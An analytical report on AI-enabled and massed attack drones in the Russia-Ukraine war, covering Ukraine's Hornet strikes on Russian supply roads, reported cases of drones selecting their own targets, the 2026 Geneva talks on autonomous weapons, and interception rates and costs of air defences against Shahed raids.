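Even rare exceptions to a policy of human approval would add up at this scale. If crews let the software choose the target on one flight in a hundred, 10,000 launches would include 100 attacks that nobody approved.

### Why the counts differ

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 5 May that mid-range strikes, meaning those beyond 20 km, had quadrupled between February and April. His defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said they had doubled between March and April. The two claims are consistent if strikes also doubled between February and March, but both come from the same government and neither includes a starting number.

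Outside analysts count strikes they can confirm, usually from video. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) relies on footage its analysts have geolocated. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives a monthly total without naming the analysts behind it. The French researcher Clément Molin keeps his own tally, which RBC-Ukraine (2026) and Re: Russia cite.

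| Source | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for the Study of War | Vehicles hit near highways, located from footage | May, up to the 25th | At least 35 |
| RSIS | Strikes on logistics vehicles | May | 130 |
| Molin, in RBC-Ukraine | Strikes on trucks and transport vehicles | 1 May into June | At least 500 |
| Molin, in Re: Russia | Mid-range strikes on any target | January to early June | 1,000 |
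| Rozouvan's defence source | Hornets used, with no count of hits | June to August | More than 10,000 |

Most of the gap comes from counting launches in one case and confirmed hits in the others. Analysts can confirm a hit only if the drone, or a second one watching, sent back video, the unit published it, and it shows a recognisable landmark. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 drones are launched over three months, or about 3,300 a month. If half of them hit something, and half of those hits were on vehicles, they would hit around 830 vehicles a month. Analysts would count roughly 130 if they could confirm about one in six. Nobody has published the real shares, but a moderate drop-off at each stage would explain the difference without anyone inventing numbers.

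The targets differ too. About 35 per cent of Molin's thousand strikes hit ammunition depots and other storage sites, 20 per cent transport infrastructure, 12 per cent energy sites, and 10 per cent air defences and radars. The campaign grew between May and September, and Ukraine flew mid-range drones besides the Hornet, such as the Darts.

The sources also disagree about where the targets were. Rozouvan's report places the 10,000 Hornets' targets "inside Russia". The Institute for the Study of War and RSIS describe a campaign mainly in occupied Ukraine, above all on the highway along the Sea of Azov that links Russia to Crimea and on the road from Mariupol to Donetsk. Nine of the 13 strike videos France 24 examined came from more than 80 km behind the front, and the places its report names are around Mariupol and Donetsk. Some Hornets have probably struck Russia itself, since Russian sources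 reported them in the direction of Belgorod, a Russian border region. But most published evidence points to occupied Ukraine, so "inside Russia" probably includes occupied land. The distinction matters for escalation because an American-made drone that hits Belgorod has crossed an international border.

### Defending a road

The Azov officer said the choice of targets depends on how cargo moves. Near the front, soldiers carry supplies on their backs. Further away, supplies travel by car, then truck, then long-haul trailer, and finally train. Destroying a car near the trenches deprives the Russians of perhaps 40 litres of fuel, whereas a tanker carries several tonnes. The area to defend also grows with distance from the front, so guards are spread more thinly where the loads are larger.

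Russian units responded with anti-drone nets far behind the front and, according to the officer, people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. Mariupol is 90 miles (145 km) from the front near Donetsk (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine Has A Truck-Hunting A.I. Drone*). Guarding that road at the officer's spacing would take 2,900 people at a time, or 8,700 in three shifts. Russian assessments judged nets ineffective against the Hornet, and small arms nearly so unless a bullet hit the battery, warhead or flight controller. They rated interceptor drones, including the Russian Elka, as the best defence. These drones destroy other drones in flight.

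Some crews painted their trucks with white zebra stripes or swirls to confuse the recognition software. This might work for a while, but Ukrainian engineers could add pictures of striped trucks to the software's training images. The Azov officer estimated that jamming made up only about 10 per cent of Russia's defence against his drones, and said that AI also helped with navigation and identifying targets.

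When American HIMARS rocket launchers began destroying Russian depots in 2022, Russia successfully adapted by moving the depots back and splitting them up. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile specialist cited by Re: Russia, doubts that this will work against drones that patrol the road, because a more distant depot means a longer drive under attack. RSIS suggests mobile fire teams with constant surveillance, at great expense. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian advance slowed as Ukraine targets logistics, ISW says* (2026) reported that on 21 May the Russian-installed head of Kherson region limited cargo vehicles on part of the coastal highway. RSIS links restrictions on that road to mines dropped by Ukrainian drones.

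The campaign appears to have hurt Russian supply. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Russian military blogger, who had little to gain by flattering Ukraine, described fuel shortages and disrupted troop rotations and ammunition deliveries in occupied Donetsk and Luhansk. But the Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko warned in June that control of several roads did not amount to paralysis, which he thought would take thousands of sorties a day. Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day, far below that rate.

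Russia's alternatives to the roads have since worsened. Drone attacks halted shipping through the Sea of Azov in July, and in November Ukrainian drones and missiles brought down a span of the road bridge between Russia and Crimea. Trains still crossed the damaged rail bridge next to it, but slowly (Hill, 2026, *Ukraine Update*).

### The effect on the front

According to RSIS, the Russian offensive slowed as the strikes increased, and in May Russia suffered its first monthly net loss of territory in years. The May loss is in doubt. The Black Bird Group, which maps the war from open sources, counted a Russian gain of 82 square kilometres that month, and the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState counted a gain of 14. The Institute for the Study of War recorded a net Russian loss of 116 square kilometres in April but only about 70 for February to May as a whole, so by its count Russia made a small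 net gain across February, March and May.

These differences are tiny for a front about 1,100 km long. Spread along it, Black Bird's 82 square kilometres would make a strip 75 metres wide. Small groups of infantry from both sides hold intermingled positions, so the estimates depend on when a mapper counts a field with a few Russian soldiers in it as Russian. The slowdown in Russia's advance is much better established than the reversal. From February to May, Russia gained between 165 and 440 square kilometres by the two mapping projects' figures, compared with 950 to 1,150 in the same months of 2025.

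The timing suggests that attacks on trucks were not the main cause of Russia's slowdown. Russia's advance slowed in February, while the Institute for the Study of War dates the campaign against the main highways to May. Strikes on Russian air defences had been increasing since late 2025 and may have contributed earlier. Yet combat activity in the first five months of 2026 was higher than a year before, according to a count that Re: Russia cites. Russian troops attacked more often but took less ground, which suggests that resistance at the front slowed them more than a shortage of supplies.

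Russian forces were short of men. The analyst Janis Kluge estimated from regional budgets that Russia recruited 71,200 contract soldiers in the first quarter, while its casualties for the same period are estimated at about 90,000. Re: Russia concludes that the Russian force shrank by about 40,000, or 5 per cent, between January and May. That estimate is probably too high, because casualties include wounded soldiers who later return to duty. But even a much smaller shortfall would affect an army that relies on a steady flow of infantry to advance.

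Russia began fitting Starlink terminals to its strike drones in January, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). On 1 February SpaceX, which runs Starlink, cut off Russian users. Russian drone crews then had to put up more conspicuous antennas, which made the crews easier to find and kill. The institute calls the cutoff a catalyst and not the main cause, since the Ukrainian counterattacks in the south had started by 29 January.

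The institute also credits better planning. Ukraine had reorganised its brigades under corps headquarters and made Delta, its shared digital map, compulsory in August 2025. An analyst quoted in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that better use of drones helped, but gives "much more" of the credit to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other tools.

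Russia's own experience supports this view. In 2025 its drones weakened the Ukrainian troops in Pokrovsk by attacking their supply roads, but infantry still had to capture the city, which fell after a 22-month effort. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the advance would have been impossible without large amounts of manpower and conventional equipment.

The months after the Hornet reached full scale are a better test. On 9 June Re: Russia saw a real risk that parts of the Russian front would collapse within three to six months, but six months later they had not. Black Bird estimated that Russia lost a net 257 square kilometres from September to November, 88 of them in November, according to Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. The Institute for the Study of War, whose figures usually favour Ukraine most among the trackers, gave Russia a net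 gain of just under 20 square kilometres in November, as Smart and Pfarrer (2026) reported in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas is very likely spent, but found that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief puts Russia's 2026 gains at about 1,700 square kilometres, while Moscow claims 6,500 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). His figure equals about 5 square kilometres a day, compared with the 13.2 that the Institute for the Study of War calculated for 2025. The Ukrainian General Staff's estimate of Russian killed and wounded doubled from nearly 34,000 in May to about 68,000 in November. If that is even roughly right, manpower has become a stronger explanation for Russia's slower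 advance since the spring.

The campaign most likely deepened a slowdown that had already begun and made it harder for Russia to recover over the summer. It is even harder to say how much of that effect came from AI, because Ukraine was also flying far more drones. According to its defence ministry, Ukraine produced more than three times as many mid-range drones in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

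### Roads behind a front that hardly moves

The Azov officer's reasoning about cargo and depth should hold in any land war where an army depends on a few long roads for supplies. Several conditions made it unusually easy to act on in Ukraine. The front moved so little that launch crews could work near it for months, learning the roads and reusing the same stored maps. An ordinary Hornet flies only 50 km, and even a modified one could not cover most distances in the Pacific. In the opening weeks of a great-power war, a land front might shift by tens of kilometres, and the crews would have to move while enemy aircraft hunted them.

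A road also helps the software by confining targets to a narrow strip where most large moving objects are vehicles, whereas ships can spread out over open water. The order restricting cargo traffic probably left a higher proportion of military trucks on the coastal highway.

The Hornet's operators could usually see a picture from the drone. Ukraine kept access to Starlink, while Russia lost it because of a company's decision, and neither side destroyed the satellites. The officer said his corps also used other links, which he would not name. He requires an operator to approve each strike, which is possible only while at least one link works.

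## Drones reported to have chosen their own targets

A drone without a working link to its operator attacks either a target that a person chose earlier or one that its software chooses. Officials, investigators and manufacturers have described four occasions since 2020 when armed forces apparently left the choice to software: in Libya, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar, in the city of Zaporizhzhia and in Kyiv. Confirming each case requires evidence that the drone attacked and separate evidence that no person had chosen its target.

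### Libya, 2020

The oldest case comes from two paragraphs in a 2021 report by the United Nations experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government, with Turkish weapons and advisers, went on the offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The experts wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The experts said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability they called "fire, forget and find".

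News reports in 2021 described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, which went well beyond what the experts wrote. The experts' use of "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted Bayraktar drones did all the damage to the convoys. They also wrote that the convoys were "remotely engaged", an odd phrase for a machine acting alone. A weapon that can attack without a link to its operator can often attack with one too, and the experts do not specify in their two paragraphs how crews used the Kargu-2. The experts also give no date, place or victim for any attack by one.

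The claim that a Kargu-2 attacked people on its own remains unproven, but there is better evidence that the weapon reached Libya. The experts identified its transfer on 27 May 2020 and listed it as a Turkish breach of the embargo. The same table includes a Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, which they identified on 6 April without naming a responsible country. If a weapon did pick its own target in Libya that year, it may have been the Harpy, a much older design that has received far less attention.

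### Chasiv Yar, about 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone developer behind the best-known Ukrainian claim, described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) and the Ukrainian site glavnoe.in.ua report his account. He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front, switched to a search mode and attacked whatever they found there. They had no radio link and sent back no video. Crews then flew piloted drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

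The public account is second-hand, because a Ukrainian unit ran the test and he was not there. The piloted drones could film only the aftermath, on a stretch of front where artillery and other drones were also killing people. The date is also uncertain. Most reports place the test in 2024, but glavnoe.in.ua places it during counteroffensive operations, and in mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking Chasiv Yar. Both could be right if the test took place during a local Ukrainian counterattack.

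Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which will need a person only at the last step. But his story embarrasses his government, and he volunteered that the military never used the method more widely, which someone inventing a success to sell drones would probably have left out.

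The result also fell well short of his claim that the drones would kill everything they found. If a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, three of the ten drones hit something. With so few launches, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, which includes most of the rates reported for pilots flying by hand. One academic concluded that the test must have shown the military value of keeping a person involved, since nobody repeated it at scale. Ukraine's rules could equally explain why it stopped. The account is plausible, but it comes from one man with a stake in the story, reporting what others saw.

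### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage believe people programmed the drone, a small fixed-wing Molniya, to fly to that station. Once it was near, its software was to pick the exact point of attack, most likely the propane tanks.

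Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), adds that the drone flew in a group of about six. The conclusion that no person chose the final target depends on four findings.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting | Nobody was steering by radio | A person may have fixed the exact target before launch |
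| Each carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI programs | The drone could interpret images on board | The same computer can serve terminal guidance or navigation |
| The computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone followed landmarks to the area | How it chose what to hit there |
| Its code included the types of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks | The drone could look for a kind of object | Whether that function was running, and whether the drone would have attacked any tank it saw |

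A drone on a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna and emit no radio signal. But it would normally carry a cable spool, which the published findings do not mention, and it would have little use for stored pictures of the route.

The choice of a Jetson Orin suggests that the designers wanted more than navigation, because it is powerful enough to detect and classify objects as well. According to the Molfar and AIN investigation of Russian weapons, a cheaper board about the size of a credit card is enough to navigate by camera and to keep a drone on a target that an operator has picked. Russia already fits some Molniyas with a navigation module of this kind, the Susanin. The Jetson Orin's presence does not prove that the designers used the extra capacity on this flight.

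The code is therefore the most important finding and the hardest for outsiders to check. Reporters for the Times saw debris from two drones and photographed the computers, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin. Kramer relies on Ukrainian officials for the contents of the code. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Some of the evidence may thus come from drones of the same type that landed intact, from which investigators could learn a lot about the type but less about this attack.

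Even if the officials are right on every point, people in Russia's forces chose the civilian petrol station, and the software chose only an object within it. Under the Pentagon's directive, this could count as a semi-autonomous attack, in which an operator selects the target and software refines the aim. If the software would have steered the drone into any propane tank that came into view, including one in a neighbouring yard, the weapon was autonomous. Nobody outside Russia knows which way it was programmed.

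The drone crashed into a wall on its approach, so the software did not select the people who died either. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. The case is good evidence that Russia sent a drone with no pilot into a city and that it steered itself badly, but not that a program mistook a student for a target.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system. She called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was "experimenting" with autonomous AI. The evidence supports that claim well, but proving whether a person or the drone chose a particular target would require more.

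### Other Russian drones with the same computer

Similar hardware had turned up earlier in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin computer in it and described the drone as a smart weapon with AI, Tyson reported in Tom's Hardware. But United24 Media, reporting on a new Shahed, quoted a Ukrainian military source who said the computer handled terminal targeting in both drones and worked much like a missile's seeker.

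The word "autonomous" can be misleading too. Russian developers say their Tyuvik attack drone strikes autonomously, but according to the Institute for the Study of War, an operator first chooses the target, so this is terminal guidance.

It is also unclear how many Molniyas search for targets by themselves. Three days before the petrol station attack, DSnews's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния"* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises President Zelensky, that Russia had begun using an autonomous AI version of the Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. In September Lenta.ru, citing a Telegram channel, quoted him as saying that the drones searched for and struck targets on their own. The Times called the system experimental, and Ukraine dates the Russian tests in the city to May.

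Waves of half a dozen drones over several weeks could be both a mass attack for the people living under them and a trial for an army that launches thousands of drones of all types. Russia aimed these drones at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. Kramer found no clear reason for that choice, but fixed, well-mapped sites with distinctive objects would suit an immature recognition program.

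### Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 a Russian jet-powered drone hit a car park beside the National Opera in central Kyiv, burning more than ten cars and damaging the German embassy opposite. The next day one drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another hit a block of flats and killed one. vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that Russia increasingly attacks the city with drones that use AI to detect targets, in order to get past electronic warfare.

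The public evidence that software chose these targets is thin. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays AIN's statement that the drones of 2 December had autonomous guidance. But AIN and Molfar's investigation, which documents what Russia has been developing since 2023, was online before that strike, so it cannot include an examination of the drone that hit the car park. "Autonomous guidance" can also describe a drone following stored pictures to coordinates a person entered. On the day of the strike, an expert interviewed by УНН attributed the drones' ability to reach Kyiv to better navigation.

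Beskrestnov said that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, while one running another program strikes wherever it happens to be. The second behaviour is the one in the headline of Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*. A drone that searches for something resembling a power station is selecting a target, but one that dives once it is lost is following a rule about when to explode, which requires no AI. Either could leave a crater in a car park, as could a simple navigation error or a damaged drone falling. Debris from an interception probably caused the recent damage to the British ambassador's residence.

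Another argument is based on the timing of the attacks. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, says Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, although she notes that such drones work better at night. Luzghin concludes that Russia is using the city to calibrate camera guidance and is collecting residents' videos to see what it hit. The theory is reasonable, since ordinary cameras need light. But daytime attacks would also frighten more people, and Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, sees the strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Moscow has become more willing to take risks. Until investigators publish an analysis of the wreckage, Kyiv is the weakest of the Ukrainian cases for autonomous target selection, though improved autonomous navigation is likely.

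### What a drone without a link leaves behind

A remotely piloted attack creates records in several places. The pilot's station receives the video and can store it with the commands. Officers at headquarters may watch the same video, and the enemy can record the radio traffic. An investigator who obtained any of these records could often establish when the pilot locked on and what the pilot could see. When a drone attacks without a link to a pilot, the only record is on the drone, and the warhead usually destroys it.

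Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and Russia had not encrypted the computer. If Russia added encryption, which would be easy, investigators would find only a camera, a common computer and a missing antenna, which would fit several explanations. Even readable code shows only what a program could do. To establish what it did on one flight, investigators would need a log of the objects the camera detected, the scores the program gave them and the one it selected.

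The side that launched the drone may also know little about what it hit. According to Kokhanovskyy, the unit sent piloted drones to find out what its own weapons had hit. A commander in that position could not easily check whether an attack was lawful, or find out why seven or more drones had apparently hit nothing.

This also distorts the list of known cases, which come from a manufacturer's statements and from wrecks that fell on the defender's side. If such a drone killed soldiers in a trench and destroyed itself completely, their comrades would probably report an ordinary drone attack. The four known cases may therefore be a small fraction of the total or nearly all of it, and we cannot tell which from the reports alone.

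### Ukraine's rule and its tests in Crimea

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. It has also supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force.

Accounts of Ukraine's rule differ. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which can't be literally true because the defence ministry buys and tests terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which is more consistent with practice. A ban that protects only people would allow a drone to pick out a radar or a parked aircraft by itself. Officials at the June press event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the ban.

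By then Ukraine may already have gone beyond its public position. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks.

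Fedorov is a better source than Kokhanovskyy because he ran the ministry at the time and was admitting to something at odds with his government's position. But he gave no dates, targets or results. He is also an enthusiast for autonomous weapons. While in office, he told the Times that they were "the new nuclear weapons" (reprinted by razomua.media), and when asked about a move to the private sector, he named this kind of weapon among the projects he would like to work on. His statement is good evidence that the tests took place, but no evidence that they went well.

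Ukraine is openly moving towards full automation for drones that attack other drones. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had brought down a Shahed over Kharkiv region with 95 per cent of the process automated. The remaining part was a click by the operator, which gives Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) its title. Removing that click would be a small technical change, and much easier to justify than letting a drone hunt soldiers, because a Shahed has no crew. However, the software could still hit a friendly drone or a light aircraft by mistake.

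### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

No treaty specifically forbids drones that choose their own targets. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed to negotiations. A Swiss law professor called the result a minimal consensus (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

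The states instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so a binding rule from this forum is unlikely before 2029.

The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the states had not agreed on an immediate mandate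 to negotiate.

The two camps disagree partly about what the software replaces. Opponents of autonomous weapons compare it with a soldier, who must tell combatants from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Some experts compare it with an unguided bomb or artillery shell, which cannot detect what it is about to hit, and argue that a weapon with a camera and some ability to recognise objects would be safer. The petrol station attack weakens the second comparison in one respect, because recognition software adds no protection for civilians when its designers have trained it to find civilian objects.

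The experts will also have to define what they are regulating. A rule against weapons that "select" targets might or might not cover a drone sent to one petrol station with instructions to find the tanks. Whatever the wording, inspectors would struggle to catch violations, because a software update could make a compliant drone break the rule.

### Cost, scale and reliability

The parts are cheap. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, it is widely available there from resellers. The smaller boards that Russia uses for visual navigation cost about $100. Molfar and AIN compare them with the guidance computer of Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, which does a similar job but weighs about 20 kg and has a 25-megahertz processor. Designers can move the newer modules from one drone to another. Software that finds its own targets also gives an army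 that has lost its satellite links, as Russia lost Starlink in February 2026, one of the few ways to attack moving vehicles far behind the front.

Both sides have therefore had the means and a motive to let drones choose their own targets, and both have very probably tried it. The evidence for regular use is much weaker. Kokhanovskyy knew of no follow-up to his test, Fedorov's drone was not in mass production, and Beskrestnov claimed mass use by Russia but gave no count.

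Reliability is even harder to judge because neither army has published how many of these drones it launched or how many hit the right target. The few known outcomes are poor. Ten drones made perhaps three hits at Chasiv Yar, and in Zaporizhzhia one drone crashed into a wall and several did not explode. Drones that choose their own targets have had no public trial like Ukraine's test of terminal guidance, and such a trial would need to count wrong targets as well as misses.

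Molfar and AIN argue that an error rate of 25 per cent would not deter an attacker, because large numbers of cheap drones make up for it. That is true if the attacker counts only the targets it destroys. If 100 drones each choose a target and a quarter choose wrongly, 25 warheads land on the wrong object. Over an empty supply road, that wastes some drones, but over a city or near the attacker's own troops, it could kill many people whom nobody meant to attack.

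## Massed attack drones against air defences

An attacker can launch cheap drones in large numbers to make up for those that air defences shoot down or that miss. Russia has done this to Ukrainian cities since 2022, mainly with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia now builds under the name Geran. Iran did the same to American bases and the Gulf states in 2026. Recent official figures from both wars put the share of drones stopped at about nine in ten. Defenders have had much more difficulty replacing the missiles they need against faster weapons.

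### What a Russian raid contains

Russia launched 433 drones on the night of 31 October 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). Sixty-four were jet-powered, and the rest were propeller-driven Shaheds and two kinds of decoy, the Gerbera and the Parodiya. By morning the defenders had shot down 371, and more than 40 were still flying.

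Crews cannot safely ignore decoys, because one type, the Gerbera, can also carry explosives (ABC News, 2025). In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counted 5,131 drones that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the other 40 per cent were decoys.

Numbers matter because a defence can handle only so many targets at once. Suppose the crews around a city can stop 60 drones an hour. If 50 arrive in an hour, the crews might stop them all, but if 100 arrive, at least 40 get through. Drones may also keep radars and launchers busy while missiles arrive, including cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft, and ballistic missiles, which fall at several times the speed of sound. Russia therefore saves up drones for large attacks. Its record, according to Meduza (2026), is 948 in a day, on 24 March 2026, compared with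 an average of 208 a day that month.

Ukraine raids Russia in the same way. In late November Russia said it had shot down 1,246 Ukrainian drones overnight, according to CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026). Russia's defence ministry publishes only its interceptions, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from its figures.

The newest Gerans have jet engines and fly at least twice as fast as the propeller version. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, reports three conflicting claims about how many Russia uses. A Ukrainian industry official put the jets' share at about 15 per cent in June. The Air Force said Russia used five times as many jets in July as in June, but said in August that propeller drones still outnumbered them. Fifteen per cent of June's 5,744 drones is about 860, and five times that would be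 nearly 90 per cent of July's total, so the June estimate was probably too high.

Jet-powered drones seem harder to stop. On 13 November Russia sent 117 drones, 63 of them jets, and the defenders downed or suppressed 80, according to UNN's *рф атакувала Україну 117 дронами* (2026). That is 68 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent two weeks earlier, when 15 per cent of the drones were jets. If the defenders stopped 90 per cent of the slower drones on 13 November, they stopped only about half of the jets. But this was one small raid, and the share of jets was not the only difference.

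### How many get through

Ukraine's Air Force reports both how many drones are launched and how many it stops, and it has a stake in the second figure. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, publishes a monthly monitor that combines Air Force data with a database of strikes on civilian targets. It counted about 56,700 attacks in 2025 and found that the share of drones stopped fell from 98 per cent in February to 80 per cent in October. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) likewise put the drones' hit rate that month at close to 20 per cent. The defence had recovered by spring, even though launches had risen to 6,462 in March, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026).

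| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Drones getting through (calculated) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,300 | about 80% | 1,060 | CSIS |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 90% | 650 | Euromaidan Press, Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 720 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 640 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 90.1% | 570 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |

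Raising the interception rate from 80 to 90 per cent halves the share of drones that get through. Russia launched about 40 per cent more drones in May than in October, but about 40 per cent fewer hit their targets.

Decoys inflate these interception rates. If Russia sends 650 armed drones and 350 decoys, and the 100 that get through are all armed, the defenders have stopped 90 per cent of the drones but only about 85 per cent of the armed ones.

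The number of drones in a raid is also a poor guide to the damage. In July Russia launched fewer drones than in June, 4,861, but about twice as many missiles, 253 cruise and 123 ballistic. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation estimates that the explosive power of the weapons that got through more than doubled, and that Russian attacks killed at least 377 civilians that month. Ukraine stopped only 17 per cent of ballistic missiles in April and 41 per cent in June. The foundation links the April figure to a shortage of Patriot missiles caused by the war in Iran.

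### The cost of one kill

Analysts often compare the two sides' spending through the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of the interceptors fired per kill divided by the cost of the attacking weapon:

ratio = (price per shot × shots per kill) / price of the attacker

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's spending per kill divided by the attacker's spending on the drone destroyed. When it is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker on each kill. If each shot has a probability p of hitting and the defender keeps firing until one does, each kill takes 1/p shots on average.

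Estimates of a Shahed's price vary widely, so this section uses the price of the LUCAS, the American copy of the drone, as the attacker's cost. *Last Rounds?*, a CSIS study of American missile stocks by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, gives that price as $35,000 each. A current Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million (Small Wars Journal (2026)).

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025's interceptor drones in just four months* (2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, that interceptor drones cost dozens of times less than a Shahed. Two dozen times less would be about $1,500. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the drones' mission success rate above 60 per cent, or at most 1.7 launches per kill. The figures for the gun are assumptions, used only to show the arithmetic.

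| Defence | Price per shot | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, one fired | $3.9 million | 1 | $3.9 million | 111 |
| Patriot, two fired to be safe | $3.9 million | 2 | $7.8 million | 223 |
| Gun | $50 a round | 200 rounds | $10,000 | 0.3 |
| Interceptor drone | $1,500 | 1.7 | $2,550 | 0.07 |

Even at $5,000, the interceptor drone would cost much less than the Shahed. But the cost ratio leaves out radars, crews and the area each weapon can protect. A gun covers one site, and its falling shells limit its use over a city. An interceptor drone can patrol a wider area but cannot stop a ballistic missile.

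The ratio also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. If a Shahed has an even chance of destroying a $20 million transformer, letting it through costs $10 million on average, and a $3.9 million shot is worth the money. CSIS reasons the same way about the $1 million air-to-air missiles that American and Gulf pilots fired at Iranian drones, judging that firing them is better than taking a hit but is not a long-term solution.

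### Stocks and production rates

A rich country can afford a bad cost ratio for a long time, but it can run out of interceptors. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year, and about half go to allies. Firing one at each of the 948 drones Russia launched on its record day would have used up about 19 months of production.

More funding shortens the wait for interceptors only slowly. Army Times (2026) reported that in July the US Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, enough for about 15,000 interceptors at $3.9 million each. But CSIS estimates that a batch takes about 52 months from the budget request to the last delivery. The missiles arriving in 2026 were bought with money that Congress provided in 2023, and Lockheed Martin expects to reach 2,000 a year only by 2030.

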